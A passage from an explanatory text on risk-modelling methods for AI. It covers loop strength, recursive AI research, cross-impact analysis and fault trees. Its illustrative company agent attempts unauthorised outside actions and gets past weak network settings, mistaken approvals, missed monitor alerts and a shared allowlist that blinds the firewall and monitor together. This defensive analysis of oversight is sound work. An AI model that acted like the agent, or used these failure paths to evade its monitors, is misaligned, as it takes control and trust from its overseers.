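Multiplying the series by *g* removes its first term, so gT = T − 1, which rearranges to the formula. When *g* is 0.8, the total is 5 times the first change, or 50 tasks. When *g* is 0.6, it is 2.5 times, or 25 tasks. The formula applies only when *g* is below 1. When *g* equals 1, each turn adds as much as the last, so the total grows without limit, and when *g* is above 1, each turn adds more than the last.

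The strength of a loop is the product of the strengths of its links. Weakening any one link by a quarter therefore takes *g* from 0.8 to 0.6 and halves the total, so managers can pick the link that is easiest to weaken. They might make the agent wait whenever a reviewer has 20 requests open, which weakens the link between the number of requests and the time spent on each. A link is a leverage point mainly when its loop's strength is close to 1, because the same cut achieves much less in a weak loop. Taking *g* from 0.4 to 0.3 lowers the total only from 1.67 to 1.43.

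Dampening loops have a negative *g*, and the strengths of loops that share a starting point add up. A dampening loop of −0.2 next to an amplifying loop of 0.8 gives a total of 0.6, the same as weakening the amplifying loop to 0.6. The two options differ when the dampening loop is delayed. If the amplifying loop turns once a week and staff take eight weeks to discover unauthorised actions, the agent already has about 42 of the eventual 50 extra tasks before the dampening loop has any effect.

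This analysis assumes that *g* stays constant, which it rarely does for long. For example, the time reviewers spend on a request cannot fall below zero, so that link eventually stops having an effect. Estimating the links also takes a lot of work. Reinholtz (2025), in *Human-Guided, AI-Accelerated System Dynamics via Pipeline Algebra*, connects the low adoption of system dynamics with the work of assembling and validating causal loop diagrams.

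### Meadows's ranking

Meadows, a system dynamics researcher, ranked twelve kinds of leverage point in her 1999 essay *Leverage Points*. The table lists them from least to most powerful, with an example of each from the company.

| Rank | Place to intervene | Example |
|---|---|---|
| 12 | Numbers, such as taxes or standards | How long the agent's credentials last |
| 11 | Size of reserves relative to what flows through them | Spare hours among the reviewers |
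| 10 | Physical layout of stocks and flows | Whether the agent's machines connect to outside networks |
| 9 | Length of delays | Hours between an alert and a response |
| 8 | Strength of dampening loops | How far an incident reduces the agent's permissions |
| 7 | Strength of amplifying loops | How far quick repairs increase reliance on the agent |
| 6 | Flows of information | Whether managers can see how long each review took |
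| 5 | Rules | Who may approve an outside action |
| 4 | Power to change the system's own structure | Whether reviewers may redesign the approval process |
| 3 | Goals | Fast repairs or safe ones |
| 2 | The shared beliefs behind the goals | The belief that an agent is an ordinary tool |
| 1 | Ability to step outside any such set of beliefs | Willingness to abandon that belief when it fails |

The credentials' lifetime looked like a promising leverage point for the company because many paths to harm depend on it. But it is a number, and Meadows ranked numbers as the least effective leverage points. She allowed exceptions for numbers that control the strength of an amplifying loop, as an interest rate does for debt, and an analyst who applied her ranking mechanically would miss these exceptions.

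The evidence for the ranking is thin. Meadows improvised the first version at a meeting about world trade, drawing on decades of modelling by herself and others, and she presented the essay as work in progress rather than a recipe. She supported the ranking with examples, including one in which otherwise identical houses used about 30% less electricity when the meter was in the front hall instead of the basement. That suggests information can matter a lot, but it doesn't show that information generally matters more than delays or less than rules. To establish the order, somebody would have to compare interventions of similar cost across many systems. The list is more useful for checking whether a group has looked beyond the numbers that are easiest to adjust.

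### Regulation and competition

Koessler and Schuett cite a 2023 essay by Losi, *System dynamics and AI regulation*, as a use of causal mapping to identify feedback loops in regulating AI. In one hypothetical loop, visible harm from AI increases support for regulation, which leads to new rules and then to less harm. This loop has one minus sign, so it dampens change. But support may also depend on whether earlier rules worked. If ineffective rules convince people that regulation is pointless, legislators have less backing for the next law, which is then weaker and less effective. This second loop has no minus signs, so it reinforces success as well as failure, and a rule that visibly works makes the next one easier to pass.

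The path from harm to a new rule is also long. Somebody has to notice the harm, trace it to AI, get attention for it, pass a rule and enforce it. If 80% of the pressure to act survived each of these five steps, about a third would remain at the end. A duty to report incidents directly to a regulator could shorten the path, so it might have more effect than its modest wording suggests.

Competition between developers can also form an amplifying loop. If one company releases models faster, its rival feels pressure to keep up and cuts testing time, which speeds up the rival's releases and puts pressure on the first company in turn. The loop has four minus signs, which cancel out and make it amplifying. Two come from each company, because pressure reduces testing time and testing time reduces release speed. Koessler and Schuett say that competition that leads companies to cut corners may be an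 important source of structural risk, meaning risk from the interaction of economic, political and social forces. The loop can also slow releases, because one company's delay makes it easier for the other to wait. Its strength depends on how many days of testing a company gives up for each day its rival gains, and companies have little reason to publish that figure.

Kilian, Ventura and Bailey (2023) also studied these wider forces, but according to Koessler and Schuett they used cross-impact analysis, so their study is not an example of causal loop diagramming.

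### AI research that speeds up AI research

The mathematician I. J. Good argued in 1965 that an ultraintelligent machine could design even better machines, and that an "intelligence explosion" would unquestionably follow. *The Economics of Recursive Self-Improvement* (Cunningham, Althoff and colleagues, 2026) explains why it might not. Even if AI did all the research, progress could slow because each idea was harder to find than the last, or because research needed something AI couldn't supply.

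They ask whether AI progress could become a self-sustaining acceleration, meaning that it would keep speeding up even if the number of researchers, the supply of chips and other outside inputs stopped growing. Their loop has three links:

1. **More capable AI increases research effort.** They measure capability with the Epoch Capabilities Index (ECI), which combines many benchmarks into one score. The strength of this link is the proportional increase in research effort for each ECI point.
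2. **Research effort improves algorithms.** Better algorithms let a developer reach the same capability with less computing power. They estimate that this efficiency and research effort have both roughly tripled each year, so a 1% increase in effort has gone with about a 1% increase in efficiency. They set this link at 1.
3. **Better algorithms increase capability.** They estimate this link at 6.5, which means that a doubling of efficiency adds about 4.5 ECI points.

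The acceleration sustains itself if the product of the three links is above 1. With the last two at 1 and 6.5, the first must exceed 1/6.5, or about 0.15. Claude Opus 4.8 scores one ECI point higher than Claude Opus 4.7, so Anthropic would meet the condition if switching to the newer model raised its research productivity by more than about 15%.

Cunningham and colleagues then roughly estimated the actual figure. Claude Opus 4.8 scores 16 points more than Claude 3.7 Sonnet, which came out in February 2025, when studies had not clearly shown that AI made engineers faster. Anthropic's staff later reported that Claude made them about four times as productive. A fourfold increase spread evenly over 16 points compounds at about 9% per point, which is below the threshold.

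In terms of the formula for *g*, the loop's strength is about 0.56, because each point of capability eventually adds a little over half a point more. On that estimate, a one-point improvement from outside the loop, such as extra chips, would eventually become about 2.3 points. A loop can therefore speed up progress considerably without sustaining itself.

How secure is the conclusion that the loop is below 1? Cunningham and colleagues think that the fourfold figure is very likely too high, which supports them. Other inputs could change the answer. The estimates of yearly algorithmic progress that they cite range from 1.5-fold to tenfold, and a survey of technical workers by METR found productivity gains of 1.4 to 2 times. Putting different pairs of figures into their formula, with everything else unchanged, gives these strengths:

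| Productivity gain over 16 points | Efficiency triples each year | Efficiency rises tenfold each year |
|---|---|---|
| 2 times | 0.28 | 0.59 |
| 4 times | 0.56 | 1.18 |

Only the combination of the two highest figures exceeds 1, so the conclusion is reasonable, but the margin is not wide. Another weakness is that the calculation spreads the fourfold gain evenly over 16 points. Cunningham and colleagues expect the first link to be getting stronger, noting that the step from GPT-4 to GPT-5 helped researchers far more than the step from GPT-1 to GPT-2. If a link is strengthening, its past average can stay below 1 for some time after its current value has passed 1. For example, if the whole fourfold gain had come from the last eight points, it would be 19% per point, which is above the threshold.

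In a note for METR (2026), two of the paper's authors describe the calibration as a very loose first draft. They consider the first link the most uncertain and say they cannot rule out a long and rapid acceleration. Eth and Davidson (2025) had already argued in *Will AI R&D Automation cause a Software Intelligence Explosion?* that feedback could overcome diminishing returns if AI automated AI research. Their claim is about what happens after that automation, so a loop strength below 1 today doesn't refute it.

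### Where the research loop could weaken

A loop can pass 1 and then fall back, which Cunningham and colleagues call a growth spurt. Suppose two processes each account for half the cost of training a model, and AI can improve only one. Even if that process became free, the total cost would only halve. The loop would look strong while AI was reducing the cost of that process, and would then stall.

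*An Apple-Picking Model of AI R&D* (Cunningham and Shetty, 2026) compares AI agents, which are commonly thought to pick only the low-hanging fruit, to robots that help with an apple harvest. METR tested something similar with the NanoGPT speedrun, a public contest to train a small language model as quickly as possible. The Decoder reports that 82 improvements had made training 33 times as fast, and that METR's very uncertain estimate of the human work behind each 1% of speed was roughly 16 hours, or $2,500. METR then let six AI models work on the task with up to $10,000 to spend, and they made only small contributions. The models started from a version that people had already optimised heavily, so the test shows more about how they perform once the easy improvements are gone than about the gains they could make in a new area.

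Computing power could also limit the loop. Cunningham and colleagues cite an estimate that OpenAI used 90% of its research computing power in 2024 for experiments rather than final training runs. If each new idea needs a large experiment, a company with a million automated researchers would still have to wait for chips. Some algorithmic improvements also help only at large scale, so researchers could find better algorithms but lack the computing power to benefit from them.

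The calibration leaves out another amplifying loop, in which better models earn more revenue, the revenue buys more chips, and the chips train better models. Cunningham and colleagues expect this loop to be slower, but it adds to the total feedback and may relieve the shortage of computing power. Local opposition to data centres could dampen it. They report that such opposition led developers to cancel at least 20 American projects in the first three months of 2026.

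Even a self-sustaining acceleration might remain narrow. AI could improve rapidly at tasks whose results are quick and easy to check, such as coding, mathematics and optimising algorithms, while improving slowly at messier work. This is only partly reassuring, because those narrow skills would be enough for the company's agent to break into a supplier's server.

### What AI companies report about the loop

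Anthropic has published the most detailed figures on AI's role in its own research, which Campbell (2026) reported on 17 September in *Anthropic says Claude 'leads' 26 percent of its AI R&D work*. The company uses Epoch AI's scale, which runs from no AI involvement to full autonomy. At the second-highest level, AI "leads" a task, meaning it can complete most of the work from a high-level prompt while a person supervises. According to Mint's *AI's role in building AI surging?*, Claude led 26% of the work in August, up from less than 1% in February, and worked fully autonomously in none of the areas measured.

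The increase is striking, but it doesn't show how much faster research is going. If the 26% referred to working time, and those tasks took no time while everything else stayed the same, research would go about 1.35 times as fast. The effect could be larger, because AI also helps with tasks it doesn't lead, or smaller, because supervision takes time. Business Today's *Anthropic says Claude now leads 26% of its AI R&D work* says Anthropic acknowledges two limits, the lack of a standard method and the risk of using AI to evaluate AI's work.

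OpenAI's figures have a similar problem. A chart that Willison (2026) reproduces shows the daily cost of coding agents for the median OpenAI researcher rising from almost nothing in February to about $600 in late August. The steepest rise began in late July, and Willison guesses that researchers had gained access to the model later released as GPT-6 Astra. Researchers presumably find the agents useful, but the chart measures an input, spending, and doesn't show how much extra progress resulted.

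Todd, in *Are the last 3 months the start of an AI acceleration?*, looks at outputs instead and argues that the clearest possible signal is an upward curve in benchmark results. Todd concludes that AI has made researchers noticeably more productive, but probably not by enough to cause a large acceleration. Benchmark results rise only after the loop has taken effect. Measuring the links directly would reveal changes earlier, and Cunningham and colleagues list what companies could publish for this purpose. They found no public data on the share of research budgets that goes to running AI models, which is needed to estimate the first link. They also suggest a cheap survey that asks research managers how much more progress they would make with twice the researchers, twice the computing power, or both.

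Oversight is the most important dampening loop here, and Anthropic has released figures on it too. Mint reports that about 30,000 agents were working at a time on Anthropic's most-used internal platform in August. An automated monitor checked more than a billion of their decisions that month and blocked about 21,000, or one in 47,000. A separate system flags roughly 100,000 transcripts a week for further automated review, and about 50 of these reach a person. If the number of agents and flagged transcripts doubled while people reviewed the same number of cases, the share of flagged transcripts that a person sees would fall from one in 2,000 to one in 4,000. Anthropic's *When AI builds itself* warns that AI capable of building its own successors might increase the risk of people losing control, and that monitoring would then matter much more. The capacity for human review grows more slowly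 than the rest of this loop, so a company could start strengthening its oversight by deciding how many more cases people must review for each thousand agents it adds.

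## Cross-impact analysis

In cross-impact analysis, analysts consider how the occurrence of each event would change the likelihood of every other. This covers pairs that a feedback-loop diagram would omit because nobody had thought to connect them. The comparisons help scenario teams check that the developments they combine are consistent.

According to *Cross-Impact Method* (Gordon, 1994), Gordon and Olaf Helmer developed cross-impact analysis in 1966 and first applied it in *Future*, a game that the Kaiser Aluminum and Chemical Company gave away. Each card described a possible event and its probability, and players rolled a 20-sided die to determine whether the event happened. If it did, they turned the card over to see how much more or less likely it made other events. Players could also invest in an event they wanted, though it was sometimes better to invest in another event that would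 make the desired one more likely. In 1968, Gordon and Hayward programmed a computer to run a similar process many times and count how often each event occurred.

### Listing events and asking experts

Most studies include 10 to 40 events, which a team collects from the literature and interviews. With *n* events there are n² − n questions about how one event affects another, so 10 events need 90 answers and 40 need 1,560. That is a strong reason to keep the list short, but Gordon warns that the study excludes any influence missing from the list.

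Experts estimate how likely each event is by some future date, and then how likely it would be if each of the other events occurred. For the company with the AI agent, event *i* could be that a rival starts selling an agent that works unattended, and event *j* that the company stops requiring a person to approve its own agent's outside actions. Suppose staff give *i* a 40% chance and *j* a 50% chance, and think the chance of *j* would rise to 80% if *i* occurred.

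When staff estimated 50%, they might have assumed that the rival does nothing, or they might already have allowed for the possibility that it acts. Gordon reports that the original version of the method used estimates of events in isolation and added the interactions by computer. He considers it more elegant to ask for estimates that already take the other events into account, because the team can then check the answers against each other.

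### Checking the estimates

The check uses a basic rule of probability:

P(j) = P(i)P(j|i) + P(not i)P(j|not i).

The vertical bar means "given", so P(j|i) is the probability of *j* if *i* occurs. With the staff's figures, 0.5 = 0.4 × 0.8 + 0.6 × P(j|not i), so P(j|not i) is 0.3. The first three figures therefore imply a 30% chance that the company drops its approvals even if the rival does nothing. If the staff think that is too high, they have to change at least one of those three figures.

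The rule also limits what an expert can answer. Suppose the staff had put *j* at 20% instead. In 100 imagined futures, the rival would sell its agent in 40 and the company would drop approvals in 20. Even if all 20 were among the 40, that would be only half of them, so P(j|i) cannot exceed 0.5. In general,

(P(j) − 1 + P(i))/P(i) ≤ P(j|i) ≤ P(j)/P(i),

with the lower limit replaced by zero if it is negative. An expert who answers 0.7 might have underestimated *j* at the start or might be exaggerating the rival's effect. Gordon leaves that decision to the participants and regards what they learn from making it as one of the method's major benefits.

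These limits catch only large errors. Gordon gives a sample matrix of four unnamed events in which every entry is within its limits. Event 1 has a 25% chance, rising to 60% if event 2 occurs, and event 2 has a 40% chance. By the rule, event 1 then has a chance of less than 2% without event 2, which may be far lower than an expert who said "60%" meant. The matrix also has event 2 rising to 50% if event 1 occurs. The chance of both events should be the same whichever event the calculation starts from, but it is 12.5% (0.25 × 0.50) starting from event 1 and 24% (0.40 × 0.60) starting from event 2.

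Those two answers cannot both be right if they are ordinary conditional probabilities. They can both be right if the experts were describing causal effects, since event 2 might do a lot to bring about event 1 while event 1 has little effect on event 2. The question "If this event occurs, what is the new probability of that one?" can be understood either way, so a team has to tell its experts which it means.

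### Simulating and varying the inputs

The program usually works with odds, which are the probability that an event happens divided by the probability that it does not. A 50% chance is odds of 1 and an 80% chance is odds of 4, so the rival's launch multiplies the odds of dropped approvals by 4. In each run, the program picks an event at random, uses a random number to determine whether it occurs, and multiplies the odds of the other events accordingly. It repeats this until every event is settled, then starts a new run. After many runs, an event's new probability is the share of runs in which it occurred.

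Working with odds keeps every probability below 100%. If two events each multiply the odds of a third event by 4, its probability rises from 50% to about 94%. But multiplying assumes that the two effects don't interact, and a matrix of pairs gives experts no way to record an interaction.

If the experts judged each event in isolation, the simulation's results replace their first estimates. If they had already allowed for the other events, the results should be close to those estimates, and a large difference suggests that their answers are inconsistent.

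The team can then change an input and see how the other probabilities change. If the rival's launch becomes 60% likely instead of 40%, the chance that the company drops its approvals rises from 50% to 60%. If an agreement between the companies ruled out the launch, the chance would fall to 30%. Koessler and Schuett suggest that an AI company use this step to test a decision to release a model, by examining how the release would affect rivals' releases, investors' funding rounds and the founding of new companies. They warn that collecting and analysing the opinions can take several months.

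### Influence and dependence

A matrix also allows a cruder calculation that needs no simulation. Ignoring plus and minus signs, the sum of the changes in an event's row gives its influence on the other events, and the sum in its column gives its dependence on them. The table shows both totals for each event in Gordon's sample matrix.

| If this event occurs | Initial probability | Event 1 becomes | Event 2 becomes | Event 3 becomes | Event 4 becomes | Influence |
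|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Event 1 | 0.25 | – | 0.50 | 0.85 | 0.40 | 0.30 |
| Event 2 | 0.40 | 0.60 | – | 0.60 | 0.55 | 0.55 |
| Event 3 | 0.75 | 0.15 | 0.50 | – | 0.60 | 0.30 |
| Event 4 | 0.50 | 0.25 | 0.70 | 0.55 | – | 0.50 |
| **Dependence** | | 0.45 | 0.50 | 0.45 | 0.25 | |

For example, event 4 raises event 2 from 0.40 to 0.70 and lowers event 3 from 0.75 to 0.55, so its influence is 0.30 + 0.20 = 0.50. Event 2 has slightly more influence, but it also depends most on the other events, so they could undo an attempt to change it. Event 4 depends least on the others, which makes it a better candidate for a leverage point. Event 1 depends on the other events more than it influences them, so it may be more useful to watch than to change.

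Like counts of arrows on a causal map, the scores have the weakness that they change when an analyst splits one event into three. They also include only direct effects, so an event that affects just one other event scores low even if that second event affects everything else. An analyst can include such two-step effects by multiplying the matrix of changes by itself.

A less obvious problem arises if the experts answer as forecasters and their answers are fully consistent. The change that *i* makes to *j* is then

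P(j|i) − P(j) = (P(i and j) − P(i)P(j))/P(i).

The change that *j* makes to *i* has the same numerator but is divided by P(j), so the less likely event of any pair always appears to have more influence. In the company's case, the rival's launch raises the chance of dropped approvals by 30 percentage points, while dropped approvals raise the chance of a launch by 24. These figures differ only because the launch is less likely, and the difference doesn't show who is responding to whom.

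Koessler and Schuett say that cross-impact analysis establishes correlations, whereas causal mapping determines causal influences. This is true of the forecasting version of cross-impact analysis, and correlations are enough for checking whether a scenario is plausible. But a team looking for leverage points has to ask how deliberately causing or preventing one event would affect the others.

### Cross-impact balances

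Some critics objected that expert judgements are too weak a base for complicated calculations. Wolfgang Weimer-Jehle developed a qualitative variant called cross-impact balances in 2001 and published a full account in 2006. Weimer-Jehle (2009) explains the mathematics in *Properties of Cross-Impact Balance Analysis*. Each factor can be in one of several states, and experts rate how strongly each state of one factor promotes or restricts each state of another, usually from −3 to +3.

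To test a scenario, the analyst adds up the ratings that each possible state receives from the other factors. The scenario is consistent if every factor is in the state with the highest total. In symbols, where zⱼ is the state of factor *j* in the scenario and C is the rating,

Σᵢ C(zᵢ, zⱼ) ≥ Σᵢ C(zᵢ, l) for every factor *j* and every state *l* it could be in.

The invented matrix below describes the company's industry. Each row gives the effect of one state on the other two factors.

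| If this is the case | High competition | Strong oversight | Frequent incidents |
|---|---|---|---|
| High competition | – | −1 | +2 |
| Low competition | – | +1 | −1 |
| Strong oversight | −1 | – | −2 |
| Weak oversight | +1 | – | +1 |
| Frequent incidents | −1 | +2 | – |
| Rare incidents | +1 | −1 | – |

The two states of each target get opposite ratings, so high competition gets +2 for frequent incidents and −2 for rare ones. Weimer-Jehle recommends making the ratings sum to zero because whatever promotes one state should restrict its alternatives.

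Three factors with two states each give eight combinations. One of these has high competition, weak oversight and rare incidents. High competition passes the test because weak oversight and rare incidents both promote it, and weak oversight passes too. But the matrix rules out this combination because high competition adds 2 to the score for frequent incidents and weak oversight adds 1, so frequent incidents score +3 and rare ones score −3.

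Only the combination of low competition, strong oversight and rare incidents passes. Rare incidents are clearly favoured, at +3 against −3, but the other two factors are ties. Strong oversight lowers competition by 1, but rare incidents raise it by 1. Low competition strengthens oversight by 1, but rare incidents weaken it by 1. Weimer-Jehle counts ties as consistent but calls such a scenario "marginal". If ties counted as failures, no combination would pass.

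Analysts can also find consistent scenarios by moving each failing factor to its highest-scoring state and testing again, a procedure that Weimer-Jehle calls succession. In the sequence that starts from the investors' future, incidents become frequent, then oversight becomes strong, then competition falls, and finally incidents become rare. All eight starting points lead to the same final scenario. The steps have no durations, so frequent incidents could last a week or a decade, and the sequence is not a forecast.

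A single judgement can change the result. If frequent incidents strengthened oversight by 1 instead of 2, a future with high competition, weak oversight and frequent incidents would also pass. Competition would then weaken oversight exactly as much as incidents strengthen it, so oversight would stay weak. The argument that the industry would leave this dangerous state therefore depends on whether one expert chose 1 or 2. A team should find out which judgements can change the result and spend its time on those.

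Rare incidents might instead weaken oversight by 2 rather than 1, because legislators lose interest when nothing goes wrong. With that change, and the earlier rating restored to 2, no combination would pass and succession would cycle. Quiet years would lead to weak oversight, then to high competition, frequent incidents, strong oversight, falling competition, and quiet years again. This is a delayed dampening loop like those in causal loop diagrams, although the experts rated only pairs.

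Weimer-Jehle's example has five people who influence one another's opinions on a question. Each can agree, disagree or be indifferent, which gives 243 combinations, but only two are consistent. In both, Tom and Ray share an opinion although neither directly influences the other. A discussion group could easily have missed this.

Koessler and Schuett advise AI companies to try to estimate probabilities rather than use ratings, which Weimer-Jehle prefers. Only probabilities allow the arithmetic check, since no rule of logic determines whether an effect is a 1 or a 2. Ratings also assume that two weak influences equal one strong influence. But most experts can say that competition weakens oversight a little, while few could defend the claim that it lowers the chance of a law from 45% to 38%. For broad political factors, ratings seem more honest, as long as the team tests how changing them affects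 the results.

### A survey of AI futures

Koessler and Schuett cite *Examining The Differential Risk from High-Level Artificial Intelligence* (Kilian, Ventura and Bailey, 2022) as an application of cross-impact analysis to AI. The study, by three researchers at the US National Intelligence University, first appeared in 2022 and was published in the journal *Futures* in 2023. Its abstract describes a "hierarchical complex systems framework" and a survey of experts. In the body of the paper, Kilian, Ventura and Bailey identify the method as general morphological analysis, which sets out all the combinations of possible states and removes those that are logically inconsistent.

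The study divided the future of AI into 14 dimensions, such as the speed of progress, the type of competition and the strength of international governance. Each dimension has three or four possible conditions. The stated total is 47 conditions, but the study lists 46, which give 15,116,544 combinations.

The researchers recruited respondents from universities, AI companies including DeepMind and OpenAI, organisations that study emerging risks, and online forums and conferences on AI safety. They received 79 completed surveys on how likely the conditions were and 42 on their impact. They think fewer people answered the impact questions because these called for more speculation. People who reported only basic knowledge gave much more scattered ratings than the others.

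In their survey, Kilian and colleagues told respondents to rate each condition independently and did not ask how one would affect another. They then calculated scores for pairs by averaging the ratings. Human-level general AI had a likelihood rating of 0.51 and a competitive transition had 0.55, so the pair received 0.53. But the likelihood of two conditions occurring together cannot be higher than that of the less likely one. The average would also be the same whether one condition guaranteed the other or made it impossible, and a cross-impact question is supposed to distinguish between those cases.

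The ratings were not probabilities either. Respondents gave 66% to advanced AI arriving in 20 to 40 years, 43% to it arriving later and 42% to it arriving sooner. These options barely overlap, yet their ratings add up to 151%.

Koessler and Schuett themselves describe cross-impact analysis as collecting forecasts that are conditional on each of the other events. Kilian and colleagues collected no conditional forecasts, so "cross-impact analysis" is the wrong name for their study. They may have had a practical reason, since asking about every pair of conditions from different dimensions would have required nearly 2,000 answers from each respondent, compared with about 90 for separate ratings of likelihood and impact.

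Kilian and colleagues also calculated correlations between the ratings and used a clustering algorithm to sort the pairs into four groups, from which they wrote four scenarios.

| Scenario | Main features | Main risks |
|---|---|---|
| Balancing Act | Slow progress, national isolation, widely available technology, advanced AI after more than 40 years | Misuse, especially cyberattacks |
| Accelerating Change | Moderate progress in several countries, power moving from states to large companies, advanced AI in 20 to 40 years | Structural harm as change outpaces institutions |
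| Shadow Intelligent Networks | Many limited AI systems that interact and adapt, advanced AI in 20 to 40 years | Misaligned goals and runaway networks |
| Emergence | Sudden progress outside the West during an arms race, advanced AI within 20 years | System failures, hidden misalignment and power-seeking |

Of the four scenarios, Emergence is considered the least likely and the most harmful. However, the algorithm grouped pairs with similar scores without testing whether their conditions would occur together. An arms race and sudden progress may share a scenario only because respondents rated both as high in impact (0.86 and 0.88). The scenarios are reasonable prompts for discussion, but they don't show that an arms race makes sudden progress more likely.

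The individual ratings are more informative. Respondents gave sudden progress the highest impact of any condition but a likelihood of only 0.45. They rated power-seeking by AI systems high on both impact (0.84) and likelihood (0.65). These ratings reflect the opinions in 2022 of people who chose to answer. *Prioritization of Risks from Artificial Intelligence* (Noetel, 2026) reports a larger and more recent exercise, in which 272 experts rated 24 AI risks over three rounds in late 2025. They expected dangerous capabilities to be among the sources of the five most severe harms within five years. Like the 2022 respondents, they rated the probability and severity of each risk rather than the effect of one risk on another.

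True cross-impact studies of AI risk seem to be rare. *When and How AI Should Assist Brainstorming for AI Impact Assessment* (2026) considers cross-impact analysis among about 30 methods for looking ahead and excludes it. AI has also been used to carry out the analysis. In *AI-Simulated Expert Panels for Socio-Technical Scenarios and Decision Guidance*, Ross and Ross (2026) had AI-simulated experts fill in a cross-impact balance matrix on Germany's energy transition. Simulated experts would make it practical to ask 2,000 questions, but a team would still need people to check the judgements the result depends on, especially if the subject were AI risk.

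### Likely futures and extreme ones

Koessler and Schuett caution that simulations focus on the most likely scenarios and may neglect extreme outcomes such as catastrophes. Suppose that on a given night at the company, the firewall could fail, the monitor could miss the agent, and the engineer on call could be unreachable. Each problem has a 10% chance of happening, which rises to 30% if one of the others has happened. In a simulation with these illustrative figures, nothing goes wrong in about 78% of runs, and all three go wrong in about 1.9%. An analyst who looks only at the most common outcomes will miss the triple failure, which leads to a day of unauthorised activity.

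The simulation still produces that outcome in about 190 of 10,000 runs, and the analyst can look up those runs. For much rarer outcomes, the analyst can treat one of the events as certain and simulate the rest. Analysts can therefore avoid neglecting such outcomes if somebody decides in advance which ones to look for.

A harder problem is that no expert supplied the 1.9% figure. The experts' answers about pairs are compatible with any chance from 0% to 3% that all three fail together. The program gets 1.9% by multiplying the odds, as if the first two failures had separate effects on the third. If a single power cut is the usual reason that any two of them fail, it will probably cause the third to fail too, and the true chance is near 3%. A team worried about a particular combination of failures should ask its experts about the whole combination.

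Cross-impact balances avoid the original objection because the analyst can test every combination, however improbable. But this variant discards inconsistent combinations, and a catastrophe can happen while a system is briefly in one of them. In the invented matrix, the combination of high competition, weak oversight and frequent incidents fails the consistency test, yet succession from the investors' future passes through it. Ross and Ross add temporary shocks to the impact scores, which can move a system into a state it would not otherwise reach. A team looking for catastrophes should keep the rejected combinations and ask how long the industry could stay in each.

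## Fault trees and event trees

Before a team can ask its experts about a whole combination of failures, it has to know which combinations matter. A fault tree helps to find them by working back from an unwanted event at the top of the diagram. An event tree then shows what follows depending on which safeguards work and which fail.

*Open Problems in AI Risk Modeling* (Jackson, Raman and colleagues, 2026) traces the first large-scale use of both methods to a 1975 study of nuclear reactor safety. *Fault Tree Handbook* (Vesely, Goldberg and colleagues, 1981), written for the US Nuclear Regulatory Commission, became the standard reference. At NASA, an early calculation gave such a low probability of mission success that it discouraged the agency from quantitative risk analysis until after the Challenger accident in 1986, according to the agency's *Fault Tree Handbook with Aerospace Applications*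 (2002).

### AND gates and OR gates

Gates connect each event in a fault tree to its causes. With an AND gate, the upper event occurs only if all the events below it occur. With an OR gate, any one of them is enough.

For the company with the AI agent, the top event is unauthorised activity that lasts more than a day. The numbers are again illustrative, and are probabilities over one year.

- **Unauthorised activity lasts more than a day** (AND)
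  - The agent attempts an unauthorised action: 0.20
  - Prevention fails (OR)
    - Access is wrongly configured: 0.10
    - A reviewer wrongly gives approval: 0.05
  - Detection fails (OR)
    - The monitor misses the activity: 0.20
    - Staff ignore the alert: 0.10

Suppose that the basic events are independent, so that knowing about one doesn't change the chance of another. The probability of an AND gate is then the product of the probabilities below it. For an OR gate, it is easier to calculate the chance that none of the causes occurs and subtract that from 1:

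P(prevention fails) = 1 − 0.90 × 0.95 = 0.145

P(detection fails) = 1 − 0.80 × 0.90 = 0.28

P(top event) = 0.20 × 0.145 × 0.28 = 0.0081

This is about one chance in 123. The two preventive controls don't back each other up, because the agent can get out through a badly configured network without approval, or through a properly configured one with approval. If the company changed its system so that an outside action needed both an open route and an approval, the OR gate would become an AND gate. Prevention would then fail with probability 0.005 instead of 0.145, making the top event 29 times less likely. Halving any one of the five inputs would at best halve the top event's probability.

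### Minimal cut sets

A minimal cut set is a smallest combination of basic failures that is enough to cause the unwanted event. The analyst lists these sets by taking one event from each OR gate in every possible combination, which gives four sets for this tree.

| Minimal cut set | Probability |
|---|---|
| Attempt, wrong access, monitor misses it | 0.004 |
| Attempt, wrong access, alert ignored | 0.002 |
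| Attempt, wrong approval, monitor misses it | 0.002 |
| Attempt, wrong approval, alert ignored | 0.001 |

An attempt with wrong access, wrong approval and a blind monitor would also cause the top event, but that set is not minimal, because the event would still occur without the wrong approval. The four probabilities add up to 0.009, slightly more than 0.0081, because two cut sets can occur together and the sum counts those cases twice.

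Analysts can list the cut sets without assigning probabilities. *An introduction to fault tree analysis* classes this list as the qualitative result of the method, separate from the quantitative one. This is useful for AI, where people may agree on what would have to go wrong long before they agree on how likely it is. Touzet and colleagues also suggest using cut sets to decide which parts of a scenario to quantify first.

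The attempt belongs to all four cut sets, so preventing it would prevent the top event. Counting arrows on a causal map would not have shown this. Every cut set here contains more than one event, so no single failure is enough to cause the top event.

### A common cause

The calculation so far assumes that prevention and detection fail for separate reasons. Suppose that the firewall and the monitor both rely on the same list of approved addresses. If somebody adds the supplier's server to that list by mistake, the firewall lets the agent through and the monitor treats the traffic as normal. This is a common-cause failure, in which one cause defeats several safeguards.

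Give the mistake a probability of 0.02. Either it happens, and both layers fail together, or it doesn't, and they fail with their earlier probabilities:

P(top event) = 0.20 × (0.02 + 0.98 × 0.145 × 0.28) = 0.0120

The total rises by almost half, to about one chance in 84. The mistake is less likely than any other failure in the tree, but it creates a cut set of only two events, the attempt and the wrong entry. That set has a probability of 0.004, the same as the most likely of the original four cut sets.

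The shared list also makes the earlier redesign much less effective. If outside actions needed both an open route and an approval, but the wrong entry still bypassed both layers, the top event would have a probability of 0.0043. That is less than a threefold reduction from 0.0120, compared with the 29-fold reduction calculated from the tree without a common cause.

### Ranking the controls

An importance measure shows how much each basic event matters to the top event. Birnbaum's measure is the change in the total per unit change in one input. When the basic events are independent, as they are once the wrong entry has its own place in the tree, it equals the difference between two totals:

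I(i) = P(top event if *i* occurs) − P(top event if *i* does not occur).

The top event has a probability of 0.20 if the wrong entry is present, since only the attempt is still needed, and 0.0081 if it is absent. The difference, 0.192, is the entry's importance. Lowering the probability of the wrong entry by one percentage point would lower the top event's probability by about 0.0019.

| Basic event | Probability | Birnbaum's measure | Fall in the total if the event never occurred |
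|---|---|---|---|
| Wrong entry on the shared list | 0.02 | 0.192 | 0.0038 |
| Agent attempts an unauthorised action | 0.20 | 0.060 | 0.0120 |
| Access wrongly configured | 0.10 | 0.052 | 0.0052 |
| Approval wrongly given | 0.05 | 0.049 | 0.0025 |
| Monitor misses the activity | 0.20 | 0.026 | 0.0051 |
| Alert ignored | 0.10 | 0.023 | 0.0023 |

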